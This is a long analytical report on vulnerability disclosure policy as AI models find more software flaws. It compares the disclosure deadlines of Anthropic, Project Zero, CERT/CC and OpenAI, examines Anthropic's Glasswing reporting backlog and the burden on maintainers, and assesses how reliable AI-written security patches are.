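OpenAI can publish without the vendor's consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor hasn't acted with proper diligence. These conditions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion and give the vendor no date to plan around. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explains that it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Anthropic and Project Zero conclude from the same growth in AI discovery that vendors should get less time. All three may be right about the facts, because a flaw can be both slower to fix and harder to keep secret. They disagree about which matters more,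 and OpenAI settled its position before most of the 2026 evidence on duplicates existed.

### One critical bug under each policy

Suppose a finder reports a critical bug on 1 March 2027. The vendor replies the next day, nobody is known to be exploiting the bug, and the fix comes out on 10 April, 40 days after the report.

| Policy | Details become public | Position relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|
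| Anthropic, without an extension | 31 March | 10 days before |
| Anthropic, with a 14-day extension | About 10 May | 30 days after |
| CERT/CC | 15 April | 5 days after |
| Project Zero (Full 60) | 30 April | 20 days after |
| Project Zero's former 90+30 rule | 10 May | 30 days after |
| Zero Day Initiative | No set date | After the fix, which came 80 days before the deadline |
| OpenAI | No set date | Probably after the fix, with the vendor's consent |

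Under Anthropic's policy, the outcome depends on whether the vendor asks for more time. With the extension, the deadline moves to 14 April and the fix arrives four days before it, so Anthropic waits another 30 days before publishing the full details. Without it, users are exposed for ten days to anyone who reads the report. If the maintainer had persuaded Anthropic that the bug was only medium severity, the deadline would have been 15 April and the vendor would have needed no extension.

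Under Project Zero's rule for 2028, publication would come ten days before the fix, as it would under Anthropic's rule without the extension. The vendor couldn't prevent this by asking for more time.

The policies also differ if the vendor never replies. Anthropic would turn to a coordinator around 16 March and publish on 31 March. The Zero Day Initiative, which gives the most time to a vendor that replies, could publish as early as 22 March. CERT/CC would publish on 15 April, and Project Zero on 30 April.

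### Vendors' objections to shorter deadlines

Before announcing Full X, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried most that an immediate cut to the deadline would reveal unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts that waiting still has some short-term benefit, which is why the deadline falls in stages.

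Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because a report usually describes only one part of a full attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work. It added that anyone able to do that work could find other bugs to use. This argument is much weaker now that models can write exploits. If attackers can get from a patch to an exploit almost at once, as the team now assumes, a detailed report should help them at least as much as a patch does. The case for publishing unfixed flaws now depends more on attackers finding the same bugs themselves.

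If an attacker has a small daily chance *a* of finding a flaw, and the repair takes *R* days, the attacker knows about the flaw before the fix for roughly *aR*²/2 days on average. *R* is squared because a longer repair gives the attacker more time both to find the flaw and to use it. At the high rediscovery rate, with one attacker for every 20 finders who report, *a* is about 0.00065. An 80-day repair then gives an attacker 2.1 days on average, and a 25-day repair gives 0.2 days.

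Suppose a shorter deadline cut the typical repair from 80 days to 25, but the finder published each flaw that missed the deadline ten days before its fix. These repair times are invented. The deadline would reduce exposure by about 1.9 days per flaw and add ten days for each miss, so it would break even if about one flaw in five missed the deadline. At RAND's much lower rate, it would break even at about one in 450. The calculation treats one attacker knowing about a flaw as being as bad as every attacker knowing, which favours the short deadline. It also ignores users who could protect themselves once they heard about the flaw.

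Under Project Zero's old policy, 15% of flaws were still unfixed on day 90. With a 30-day deadline, vendors would have to work much faster to keep the share of flaws unfixed at the deadline below one in five. Lowering the deadline in stages is therefore easier to defend than going straight to a hard 30 days, and Anthropic's extension partly serves the same purpose for vendors that cooperate. CERT/CC refuses to go below 45 days because, it says, even 45 is hard for a large organisation and a shorter limit "won't realistically help the problem".

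Vendors also told Project Zero that a strict deadline would make them handle its reports before more serious ones from other people. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors did this. It hoped that more researchers would set deadlines, so that vendors would go back to ranking flaws by their impact. That could work for a vendor with enough staff to fix everything on time. An understaffed vendor will miss some deadlines, and its users are better off if those are for minor flaws. Anthropic's two deadlines slightly encourage vendors to fix serious flaws first, while Project Zero's single deadline leaves the order up to them.

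The vendors' other concern was that some of them would decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. This is plausible, since a vendor certain to miss day 30 gets no credit under the policy for finishing on day 35 instead of day 60. Its users would still benefit from the earlier fix, though, and customers may well complain once the flaw is public. Project Zero again points to the gradual schedule, which Silvanovich calls "challenging but realistic". Nobody can test that description until vendors have worked under the 60-day deadline for several months.

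Microsoft made a more basic objection years earlier, when the Zero Day Initiative first announced a six-month limit. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* reports that Mike Reavey, then director of Microsoft's Security Response Center, said no single time frame suits every flaw because some fixes take longer to write and test. Repair times do vary, but letting the vendor alone decide how much time each flaw needs would restore the arrangement under which fixes took more than six months. A standard deadline with a few published grounds for an extension deals with most of his objection.

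### Hardware, infrastructure and protocols

Some flaws, such as Spectre and Meltdown, take longer than 90 days to fix even when everyone works hard. A power company may be able to update its control systems only during planned maintenance. If the flaw is in a protocol, the people who maintain the standard must agree on a change before vendors can adopt it. Updated products may then have to keep working with old ones for years.

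Project Zero applies its normal deadline to hardware and grants exceptions case by case. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases. Those two sets of processor flaws got 216 days. Four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, which connect phones to mobile networks and which attackers could reach over the internet, got between 136 and 174 days. Four other exceptions were for flaws that attackers were already using. The team extended the seven-day deadline for these to between 23 and 101 days, sometimes because it judged that publishing would make an ongoing attack worse.

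Silvanovich says such exceptions will continue but remain rare, so a hardware maker can't plan on getting one. She wants every vendor to prepare for the sudden disclosure of a serious flaw, because attackers may find it first. That preparation includes ways to protect users without a patch, such as switching off the affected feature remotely where possible.

Anthropic and CERT/CC say in advance which kinds of flaw can get more time. Anthropic will agree a separate timeline with the vendor if the software is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or if the fix requires a change to a specification. CERT/CC extends its 45-day deadline for changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system. When many projects share a mistake, Anthropic also aims to inform all affected parties before it publishes.

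"Hard to deploy" could describe much important software, so vendors will be tempted to claim it. Extra time also leaves the people who run these systems exposed for longer if an attacker finds the flaw. A finder who agrees to six months could ask the vendor to give operators a temporary protection within the first few weeks. CERT/CC already allows for something similar, since it may privately inform critical infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk.

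### Anthropic's overdue reports

A deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they believe that the finder will keep it. Project Zero has published 95 unfixed flaws, which shows that it will keep its deadlines. Anthropic had a 90-day deadline throughout 2026 but didn't always publish when it expired.

In June 2026 Garrity counted ten findings on Anthropic's public ledger that were past the 90-day deadline and still undisclosed. Another 168 were due to reach it within a month, a period he called "the real test". Garrity later reported that the ledger was not updated again until early September. Any finding that passed its deadline during the summer therefore did not appear there on time, though some may have been fixed or published elsewhere in the meantime.

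On 16 November Anthropic confirmed that some high and critical findings were more than 90 days old and still private. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the findings on its dashboard. It did not say how many there were or why it had held them back. Zorz observed that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long.

The delay may have been justified. Publishing many serious, unfixed flaws at once could have done harm, especially to projects run by a few volunteers who had more reports than they could handle, and Anthropic's policy describes its deadlines as aims and allows exceptions. But Anthropic could have granted the extensions one at a time, before the deadlines passed, and told each maintainer the new date. When deadlines lapse without notice, maintainers learn that they can miss the next one too, which makes the new 30-day limit less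 believable.

The extra 30 days end no earlier than mid-December 2026. Checking whether Anthropic then publishes will take some effort. Anthropic updates its ledger only in occasional batches, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity also found that the reveal date shown for a finding isn't necessarily the day it appeared, so an outsider would have to save copies of the ledger and compare them. Project Zero makes this much easier by using its public tracker to label each bug that missed the deadline or used the grace period, and Anthropic could do the same.

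## Sending reports at a rate maintainers can handle

A 30-day deadline is realistic only if the maintainer can start work when the report arrives. Suppose a project can fix two flaws a week and a finder sends it 20 confirmed reports at once. After 30 days the project will have fixed about eight, and the finder will publish the other 12 before they are fixed. A finder with many reports therefore has to decide how quickly to send them, and most finders decide this privately. Anthropic publishes its running totals, so outsiders can compare how fast it reports flaws with how fast maintainers fix them.

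### Anthropic's dashboard from May to November 2026

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. Over those 164 days, it reported an average of about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of patches for about three.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
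|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | +27 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Reported findings with a known patch | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported findings without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458, even if Anthropic sent nothing more.

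Anthropic had reported about 2,300 findings by early September, according to *Policy Pulse*, so its reporting also sped up, from about seven a day over the summer to more than 40 a day in the autumn. The patch rate was between three and four a day in both periods. If maintainers had been waiting for more reports to work on, it would probably have risen too.

### What the unpatched total includes

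More than half of the 5,087 reports went out after early September, so maintainers had had at most about two months to deal with the newer reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws among the 2,300 older reports, maintainers had patched only 27% of them.

The true share may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. Anthropic counts any patch it notices, even if the maintainer never answered the report or published an advisory, but it could easily miss one if the maintainer removed the flaw while rewriting the surrounding code.

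Some reports will never lead to a patch because the finding is false or the project doesn't regard it as a security problem. Such reports are probably more common among the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent without an outside firm's review. In May, Anthropic said it sent all the unreviewed reports at the maintainers' request, but by November it gave requests as only one of its reasons. Unreviewed findings fell from 71% of all reports in May to 63% in November, so a change in the mix doesn't explain the growing backlog. But the 4,458 can't be treated as a count of real vulnerabilities waiting for a fix.

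Leaving out duplicates, on the other hand, makes the reporting rate look too low. Anthropic marked 1,654 entries in its public ledger as duplicates of its other findings and excluded them from the reported total, although maintainers had already received many of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The 3,225 counted in November and the 1,654 duplicates add up to 4,879, which suggests that about a third of the bulk reports were duplicates, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If Anthropic sent all 1,654, maintainers received about 31 reports a day instead of 21.

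Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports but had not answered the other 1,452 (29%). Without a reply, a finder can't tell whether a maintainer is working on the flaw or hasn't opened the email.

### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck, which counts ledger entries with the status "fixed", gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, compares the two sources and finds that the dashboard's 629 fixes include these 217.

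Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which explains at most part of the gap between the two counts. Garrity noted in early September that the dashboard listed 421 patches. The 45 days had passed for all of those by late October, but on 2 November the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Many of the missing patches may be for findings that Anthropic sent without review, because those had no disclosure deadline and so perhaps no date for revealing the details.

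VulnCheck's other data also suggest that 217 is too low. Garrity used advisories, kernel commits and the ledger to find 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic. Some may fall outside the programme, and a CVE record doesn't guarantee a patch, though most published records of this kind come with one. So 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, while 217 is closer to the number an outsider can check in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products with Anthropic's model.

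### Hash commitments

Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, so it instead publishes a fingerprint of each finding, called a hash commitment.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, while changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a standard file, calculates its hash with a function called SHA-3-512 and lists the hash in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out what the company adds later:

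| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the finding | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and the original file, which anyone can use to recalculate the hash |
| If Anthropic withdraws the finding before revealing it | Only the hash, the commitment date and a note of the withdrawal |

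If a reader saves a hash in June and Anthropic publishes a file in December that produces the same hash, the reader knows that Anthropic had that exact description by June. Anthropic can't have copied the finding from someone who published it in August, or raised the severity rating after June.

The reader needs a dated copy of the ledger for this check. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company says it can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash.

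A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since a mistaken report has a hash too. It also doesn't prove that the maintainer received the report or that Anthropic found the flaw first. Outsiders can't tell from the ledger how many findings Anthropic is holding, because the company lists only those it has reported or plans to report. In November, 28% of the 7,349 entries were duplicates or withdrawn. If Anthropic withdrew an entry before revealing it, outsiders can't tell why.

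### The wider flow of reports

Anthropic's reports are a small part of what maintainers and vendors now receive. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by 9 November. In September, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, expected about 66,000 for the whole year. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the number for 2025.

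CVE records that credit Anthropic make up about 0.5% of VulnCheck's total. *Policy Pulse* quotes GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli as saying that no single reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume. If one company slows down, maintainers of a project it reports to heavily may notice, but most others will not, so maintainers need limits that apply to every finder.

Large vendors are also releasing more patches. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. In its first update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual. These companies can assign paid engineers to the work, which most open-source projects can't do.

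Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, which has stayed near 1.4% according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 in 100,000 CVE records compared with 700 in 50,000. The share for recent flaws may also rise as more attacks come to light.

Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited. If attackers exploited such flaws at a rate of 1.4%, the expected number would be about six, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be roughly 5%. Private reporting may have kept the number low, or the flaws may be less useful to attackers or too new to have been exploited yet. Most reports concern flaws that no attacker will use, but a maintainer can't know in advance which ones.

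Many reports reach open-source projects through GitHub, which hosts their code and lets finders write privately to maintainers. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects are enabling private reporting and that researchers are using it "at record scale".

In October, GitHub began limiting how many new private vulnerability reports one account can file in a day, both to a single project and across the site, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*. A project can also set its own daily limit and exempt finders it trusts. Finders who reach a limit can still discuss the reports they have already filed. GitHub hasn't published its limits, so finders find out what they are only when they reach one.

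These limits reduce the number of reports regardless of their quality. A researcher with 30 verified flaws faces the same default cap as someone sending 30 guesses, and a spammer could get around the cap by opening more accounts. The exemption list is more useful because a project can exempt a finder who agrees to check findings first and send them at a pace the project can manage.

### Maintainers' accounts of the load

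Michał Górny, who packages software for the Gentoo distribution, writes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that after a project has discarded the junk reports, somebody must still decide how important each remaining one is, and then either fix the flaw or explain the refusal. If the finder supplied a patch, somebody must also check that it works and breaks nothing else.

Górny adds that a maintainer's judgement may come too late, because the flaw may already have a CVE number and an absurdly high severity score. Security scanners then flag the software, and users demand an update. He has more than once hurried out updates for flaws that didn't affect Gentoo, just to stop false alarms. Some projects also release a security fix together with new features or changes to how other programs must call their code, so a packager who wants the fix has to deal with those changes too. A burst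 of reports to one project can therefore create work for many others.

Daniel Stenberg said in November that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 the team had assessed, it had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. Even with so few confirmed, the team couldn't safely skip any of the rest, because Anthropic's scanner had also found what Stenberg called "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years".

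Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Any contributor can now help with these reports, and the security team has fewer to keep secret. But attackers can read them too, and a finder who underrates a serious flaw will publish it by mistake.

Other projects were more positive. KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL as saying that 72 of 74 reports from Anthropic were valid and that five became CVEs. In Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a report with a real exploit attached was "basically job done for an engineer", who could verify it right away.

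Both projects have a company behind them, which probably makes it easier to welcome a large batch of reports. Even accurate reports can create a lot of work. wolfSSL's engineers had to read all 72 valid reports, although 67 of them had not become CVEs.

### Ways to reduce the load

The easiest measure is to ask a project how many reports it wants, and when. Anthropic says it approaches maintainers according to the severity of its findings and the number of reports they already have. It doesn't publish the pace it agrees with each project, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. Its average of 7.5 reports per project is modest, but some batches are much larger, such as wolfSSL's.

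A finder can also send the most severe findings first, as Anthropic does with findings that its outside firms have reviewed. Claude tends to rate severity higher than maintainers do, so a short list that the finder and the project rank together would be more useful.

Attaching a patch moves some of the work to the finder. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search, checks each finding and sends a reproducible demonstration. It reports 120 findings in 15 projects and says the projects have fixed 80% of them. Its average of eight findings per project is about the same as Anthropic's, but Anthropic's patch rate is 12%. The comparison is loose because KIberblick doesn't say how old its reports are or how hard the fixes were, but it suggests that the average number of reports per project isn't the main reason so many of Anthropic's remain unpatched.

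Mierczuk and colleagues found that AI-written patches were often incomplete, so a finder should have an engineer review each one before sending it. Otherwise the maintainer may spend as long checking the patch as writing a new one.

#### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

Projects that opt in to OSS Scanner get more reports sooner because they receive the model's reports without waiting for manual review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

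A core maintainer applies through a public GitHub repository and supplies a contact address and a file that builds the software. Anthropic scans the code in an environment without internet access, and other AI agents check the findings. The project then receives a batch of reports by email, each with steps to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, a proposed patch. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker could control and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave at any time.

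Before the launch, penetration testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 were good enough for Anthropic's normal disclosure process, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was false. These results are much better than curl's experience, but Anthropic chose the testers, and the sample didn't include medium or low findings, which may be less accurate.

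KIberblick criticises the service for moving the bottleneck from Anthropic to maintainers, who must also write the fixes. The terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch, require them to keep reports secret until they fix the flaw, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000. But participation is voluntary, and some maintainers had asked for the unreviewed findings.

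A more serious limitation is that the service suits the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified high and critical reports. Nine projects had joined by 10 October, including Bitcoin Core and the package manager Homebrew. A library that two people maintain in the evenings must still wait for human review of the findings. Unreviewed findings also have no fixed deadline, so a real flaw could go unnoticed in a large batch without users being told.

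#### Paid triage and funding

Paying experts to check findings spares maintainers the false ones. Anthropic uses six outside firms, which together reviewed about 27 findings a day between May and November. At that rate they would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, and Anthropic's models were adding 91 a day. More firms would help, but faster triage alone would only get confirmed flaws to maintainers sooner, and someone would still have to fix them.

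Paying maintainers would address that part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and is offering $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can cover scanning and drafting patches, but not the wages a volunteer would lose by taking a week off work to review those patches.

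The $4 million in donations comes to about $900 for each of the 4,458 reported findings without a known patch, less than the $1,280 or so OpenAI spent to find and validate each flaw in its kernel run. The comparison shows how little money has gone into repair, although the donations weren't meant to pay for every fix and many findings won't need one.

### When confirmed bugs exceed what a project can fix

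Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings as real by November, but the company had reported only 1,862 through that route. The remaining 4,147 include known duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic may have sent some of the others directly. But the company says many are real bugs it hasn't yet reported because of limited capacity.

Holding such bugs back leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds them. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its backlog at its pace then, and asked how many of the flaws attackers would exploit before they were reported.

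Sending all the reports at once can delay the most important fixes. In a hypothetical case, a volunteer has ten hours a week for security work, and a finder has 20 confirmed bugs, four of them serious. Each bug takes one hour to assess and four hours to fix. If all 20 reports arrive together and the volunteer assesses them all before fixing the serious ones, assessment takes the first two weeks, and the last serious bug is fixed after 36 hours of work, in the fourth week. If the finder sends only the four serious bugs first, the volunteer can fix them all in two weeks, and handling all 20 still takes ten weeks in total.

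Holding back the minor bugs does users little harm in this example, because the volunteer couldn't have fixed them any sooner. But this is only true if the finder ranked the bugs correctly, so the finder should tell the project how many confirmed bugs are waiting, how severe they seem and roughly which parts of the code they affect. The maintainer can then ask for a different order, look for help or decide to remove an old component instead of repairing it.

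Pacing reports doesn't help if all 20 bugs are serious. The last fix still arrives in week ten, whether the finder holds the report back or sends it at the start. Only more labour can shorten the wait, so the finder should offer tested patches or pay an engineer the project trusts. If neither is possible, it makes sense to send the serious reports anyway, with an agreed order and a realistic deadline for each, so that the project can at least warn users or switch off a dangerous feature. A finder should also send a report immediately if attackers are using the flaw or somebody else has found it.

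Sending reports gradually also gives the vendor extra time without a formal extension, because the deadline starts only when the report arrives. A finder could confirm a flaw in January, report it in June and still claim to enforce a 30-day limit. Finders should publish both the date they confirmed a flaw and the date they reported it, so that others can see such delays.

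## Preparing the patch and getting it installed

A vendor that accepts a report has to find the cause of the fault, look for similar mistakes, write and test a fix, adapt it for older supported versions, and get the update onto users' machines. AI can speed up the programming a great deal, but it helps much less with the steps that depend on release schedules, hardware and users' willingness to restart.

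### From the report to the release

A program often crashes some distance from the mistake that caused the crash. In the curl flaw of 2023, the program overwrote memory while copying a long site name because it had lost its record of which computer should look the name up. A length check just before the copy would have stopped the overflow but left that mistake in place. A developer who repairs only the symptom may leave attackers another route to the same fault.

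The vendor should also search for variants, which are other ways to trigger the fault or copies of the same mistake elsewhere. Publishing a fix without this search draws attention to any variants left unfixed. A post on the Project Zero blog describes a Windows flaw that survived because Microsoft had only partly fixed an earlier one. Fifteen people reported the remaining flaw. Incomplete fixes were a problem before AI. Project Zero judged that fuller patches and better tests could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days it saw in the first half of 2022, according to TechRadar's *Lazy software fixes are creating even more problems for security teams*.

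Once a developer has written the fix, the vendor checks for regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, explains that vendors are reluctant to hurry this step because a bad update can "brick" a device, leaving it unable to work or accept another update. If an update breaks a phone app, the user can install the next version from the app store, but a bricked phone has to go back to the manufacturer or the shop. Vendors therefore often release an update to a few users first and watch for trouble. Some updates also need another company's approval, such as a mobile operator's.

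The vendor then backports the fix, which means adapting it to older versions that customers still run. The surrounding code may differ between versions, so each may need its own edit and tests.

A finished fix usually waits for the next scheduled release. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait is half the interval between releases, or about 15 days for monthly releases, seven for fortnightly ones and three and a half for weekly ones. BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* reports that Google expected fixes to reach users 3.5 days sooner on average when it moved Chrome from fortnightly to weekly security updates, which matches the difference between those two averages. During the wait, the vendor can write the advisory, obtain a CVE number and test any workaround it plans to recommend.

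### How long the work takes

The Chrome team needs one or two days to triage a bug and write, test and release a fix, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Outside reports usually take much longer. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research and its effects, found a median of 36 to 45 days from report to fix in Chrome's public bug tracker in 2026. Google's figure probably describes a bug that engineers work on without a break, while the tracker also includes bugs that they didn't start on right away. In a 2023 emergency, Apple reported a flaw in Chrome's image handling, a developer wrote a fix the next day, and Google shipped it within five days of the report, according to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*.

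| Product | From report to released fix | From release to installation |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A few days in an emergency, often five or six weeks otherwise | Until the next restart, which may be hours or weeks away |
| Operating system | Roughly one to four months | Days with automatic updates, often more than a month in companies |
| Small library | One or two weeks | Days for projects that update automatically, months for products that contain a copy |
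| Industrial or medical device | Several months | Until planned maintenance, which may be months or years away |

The operating-system row is a rough estimate based on the Zero Day Initiative's reports, which cover many kinds of software. The median time to fix a reported flaw was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The device row is even rougher. A device maker may have to wait for a supplier's fix, test it on every model and persuade owners to take machines out of service. The CVE record for the curl flaw still listed affected Siemens devices two and a half years after curl's own fix.

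AI has not visibly shortened the Zero Day Initiative's median disclosure time, which Lbath and colleagues calculated from a sample of 1,417 advisories. AI may still be saving vendors time. The median is just below the programme's 120-day limit, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline. Vendors also had far more reports to handle in 2026, so they may have used any time they saved to fix other flaws.

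### Which steps AI shortens

AI helps most with triage and with drafting the fix. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) argues that developers can now check a proposed fix, which is faster than working out the bug and writing a fix themselves. Chrome's tracker offers some support for this, since reports that named an AI system as the finder took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix in 2026. But those reports may have been clearer or more severe than the rest, so the speed can't be attributed entirely to AI-written fixes.

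This help matters less in an emergency. Silvanovich writes that vendors already triage urgent bugs and write fixes for them quickly, and that testing and delivery limit how fast most of those fixes ship. A model can write more tests, but it can't shorten a week's trial on users' phones to an hour or make a hospital restart a machine that is monitoring a patient.

### How often AI-written patches are correct

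Most automated repair systems check a patch by running the input that caused the crash and then the project's own tests. If the program no longer crashes and the tests pass, researchers call the patch plausible. Manual review shows that many plausible patches are wrong.

A study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, also titled *SoK* (2026), examined two AI agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. Reviewers found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other's 57. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a similar audit of a newer repair system. Of the system's 51 plausible patches, 17 broke something the program was supposed to do. The other 34 were acceptable ways to block the reported fault, but only 17 of those matched the developer's own repair.

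Patches look much better in everyday use. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers merged 69% of the patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. In Defense Factory, OpenAI's automated repair pipeline for partners, engineers rolled back 0.53% of the fixes.

These figures don't contradict the audits, because they measure different things. Trail of Bits engineers had worked on the Patch the Planet patches before maintainers saw them, and some of the other 31% may have been awaiting a decision. People usually roll back a fix because it breaks something. A patch that blocks one route to a flaw but leaves another open causes no complaints, so it can stay in place. A low rollback rate is therefore good evidence that the patches broke little, but much weaker evidence that they fixed the underlying flaws.

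The contest study describes several typical errors:

- The patch adds a check where the program crashes and leaves the cause elsewhere.
- It stops an endless loop with an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions.
- It closes the path in the report but not the others.
- It removes the crash by changing behaviour that the tests don't cover.

Maintainers often have other objections too. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) notes that maintainers tend to judge AI contributions on code quality and on how thoroughly the author has tested the change, while benchmarks mainly measure whether the code works.

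A second AI system cannot yet dependably replace a human reviewer. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied repairs that passed their tests but omitted a security control, defended against only part of the problem or added a new vulnerability. AI reviewers failed to stop the confirmed cases. On a benchmark of real fixes that Lbath and colleagues cite, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time, which is useful for deciding which patches to look at first but too low to replace the reader. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) adds that such scores depend on the test set-up, including what the agent is permitted to do.

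Human patches can also be incomplete. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) point out that even developers who know the code often repair the symptom rather than the cause. They tested their own repair agent and OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities, and automatic checks showed no difference between the two. Experts who compared the patches without knowing their origin preferred the researchers' agent on 68 bugs and Codex on 39, and rated them equal on 37. A vendor relying only on automatic checks would have missed this difference.

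### What a public fix tells attackers

A fix changes the faulty code, so anyone who sees the change knows where to look for the flaw. In an open-source project, the change can become visible as soon as a developer proposes the fix in public, which may be weeks before users can install it. Vendors of closed software publish no source code, but an attacker can compare the program before and after the update. The benchmark *CyberBinGym* (2026) measures how well AI agents can work from such updates alone. Developers sometimes describe a security fix vaguely to avoid attention, but this conceals little from a model that can read every change to a project.

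Experiments show that the interval can be short. In *PoCEvolve* (2026), an automated system tried to reproduce vulnerabilities from their patches. It averaged about six to 53 minutes per vulnerability, depending on the configuration, and many attempts failed. Reproducing a fault is easier than building a reliable attack, but Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours.

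Measurements of real attacks give a less consistent picture:

| Measure | Earlier years | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first known attack (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from CVE record to CISA's list of exploited flaws | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 | 2 to 5 days in 2026 |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days in 2020–2025 | 5 days in 2026 |

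The negative number from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, means that attacks began a week before the patch on average, not that they usually start that early. If half of a group of flaws came under attack 20 days before their patches and the other half six days after, the mean would also be −7. So an increase in zero-day attacks can lower the figure even if nobody gets faster at exploiting flaws after they're patched. Most of the decline also came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

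CISA's list shows no acceleration. Each year, CISA added between 24% and 30% of the entries on or before the day the CVE record appeared, also with no trend. But the list includes only attacks that someone noticed and confirmed. The figures also cover only flaws listed within 90 days of the CVE record, which can appear later than the patch, as it did by a week in the curl case.

How quickly attackers exploit a published flaw varies widely from case to case. A researcher at the security company Dream saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz published two major flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) report in *PHP2Shell* that a week later they had seen only a few attempts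 to exploit the flaws, none successful. But some of Wiz's partners had exploits that worked against a variety of targets, so defenders could not count on attacks remaining rare and unsuccessful.

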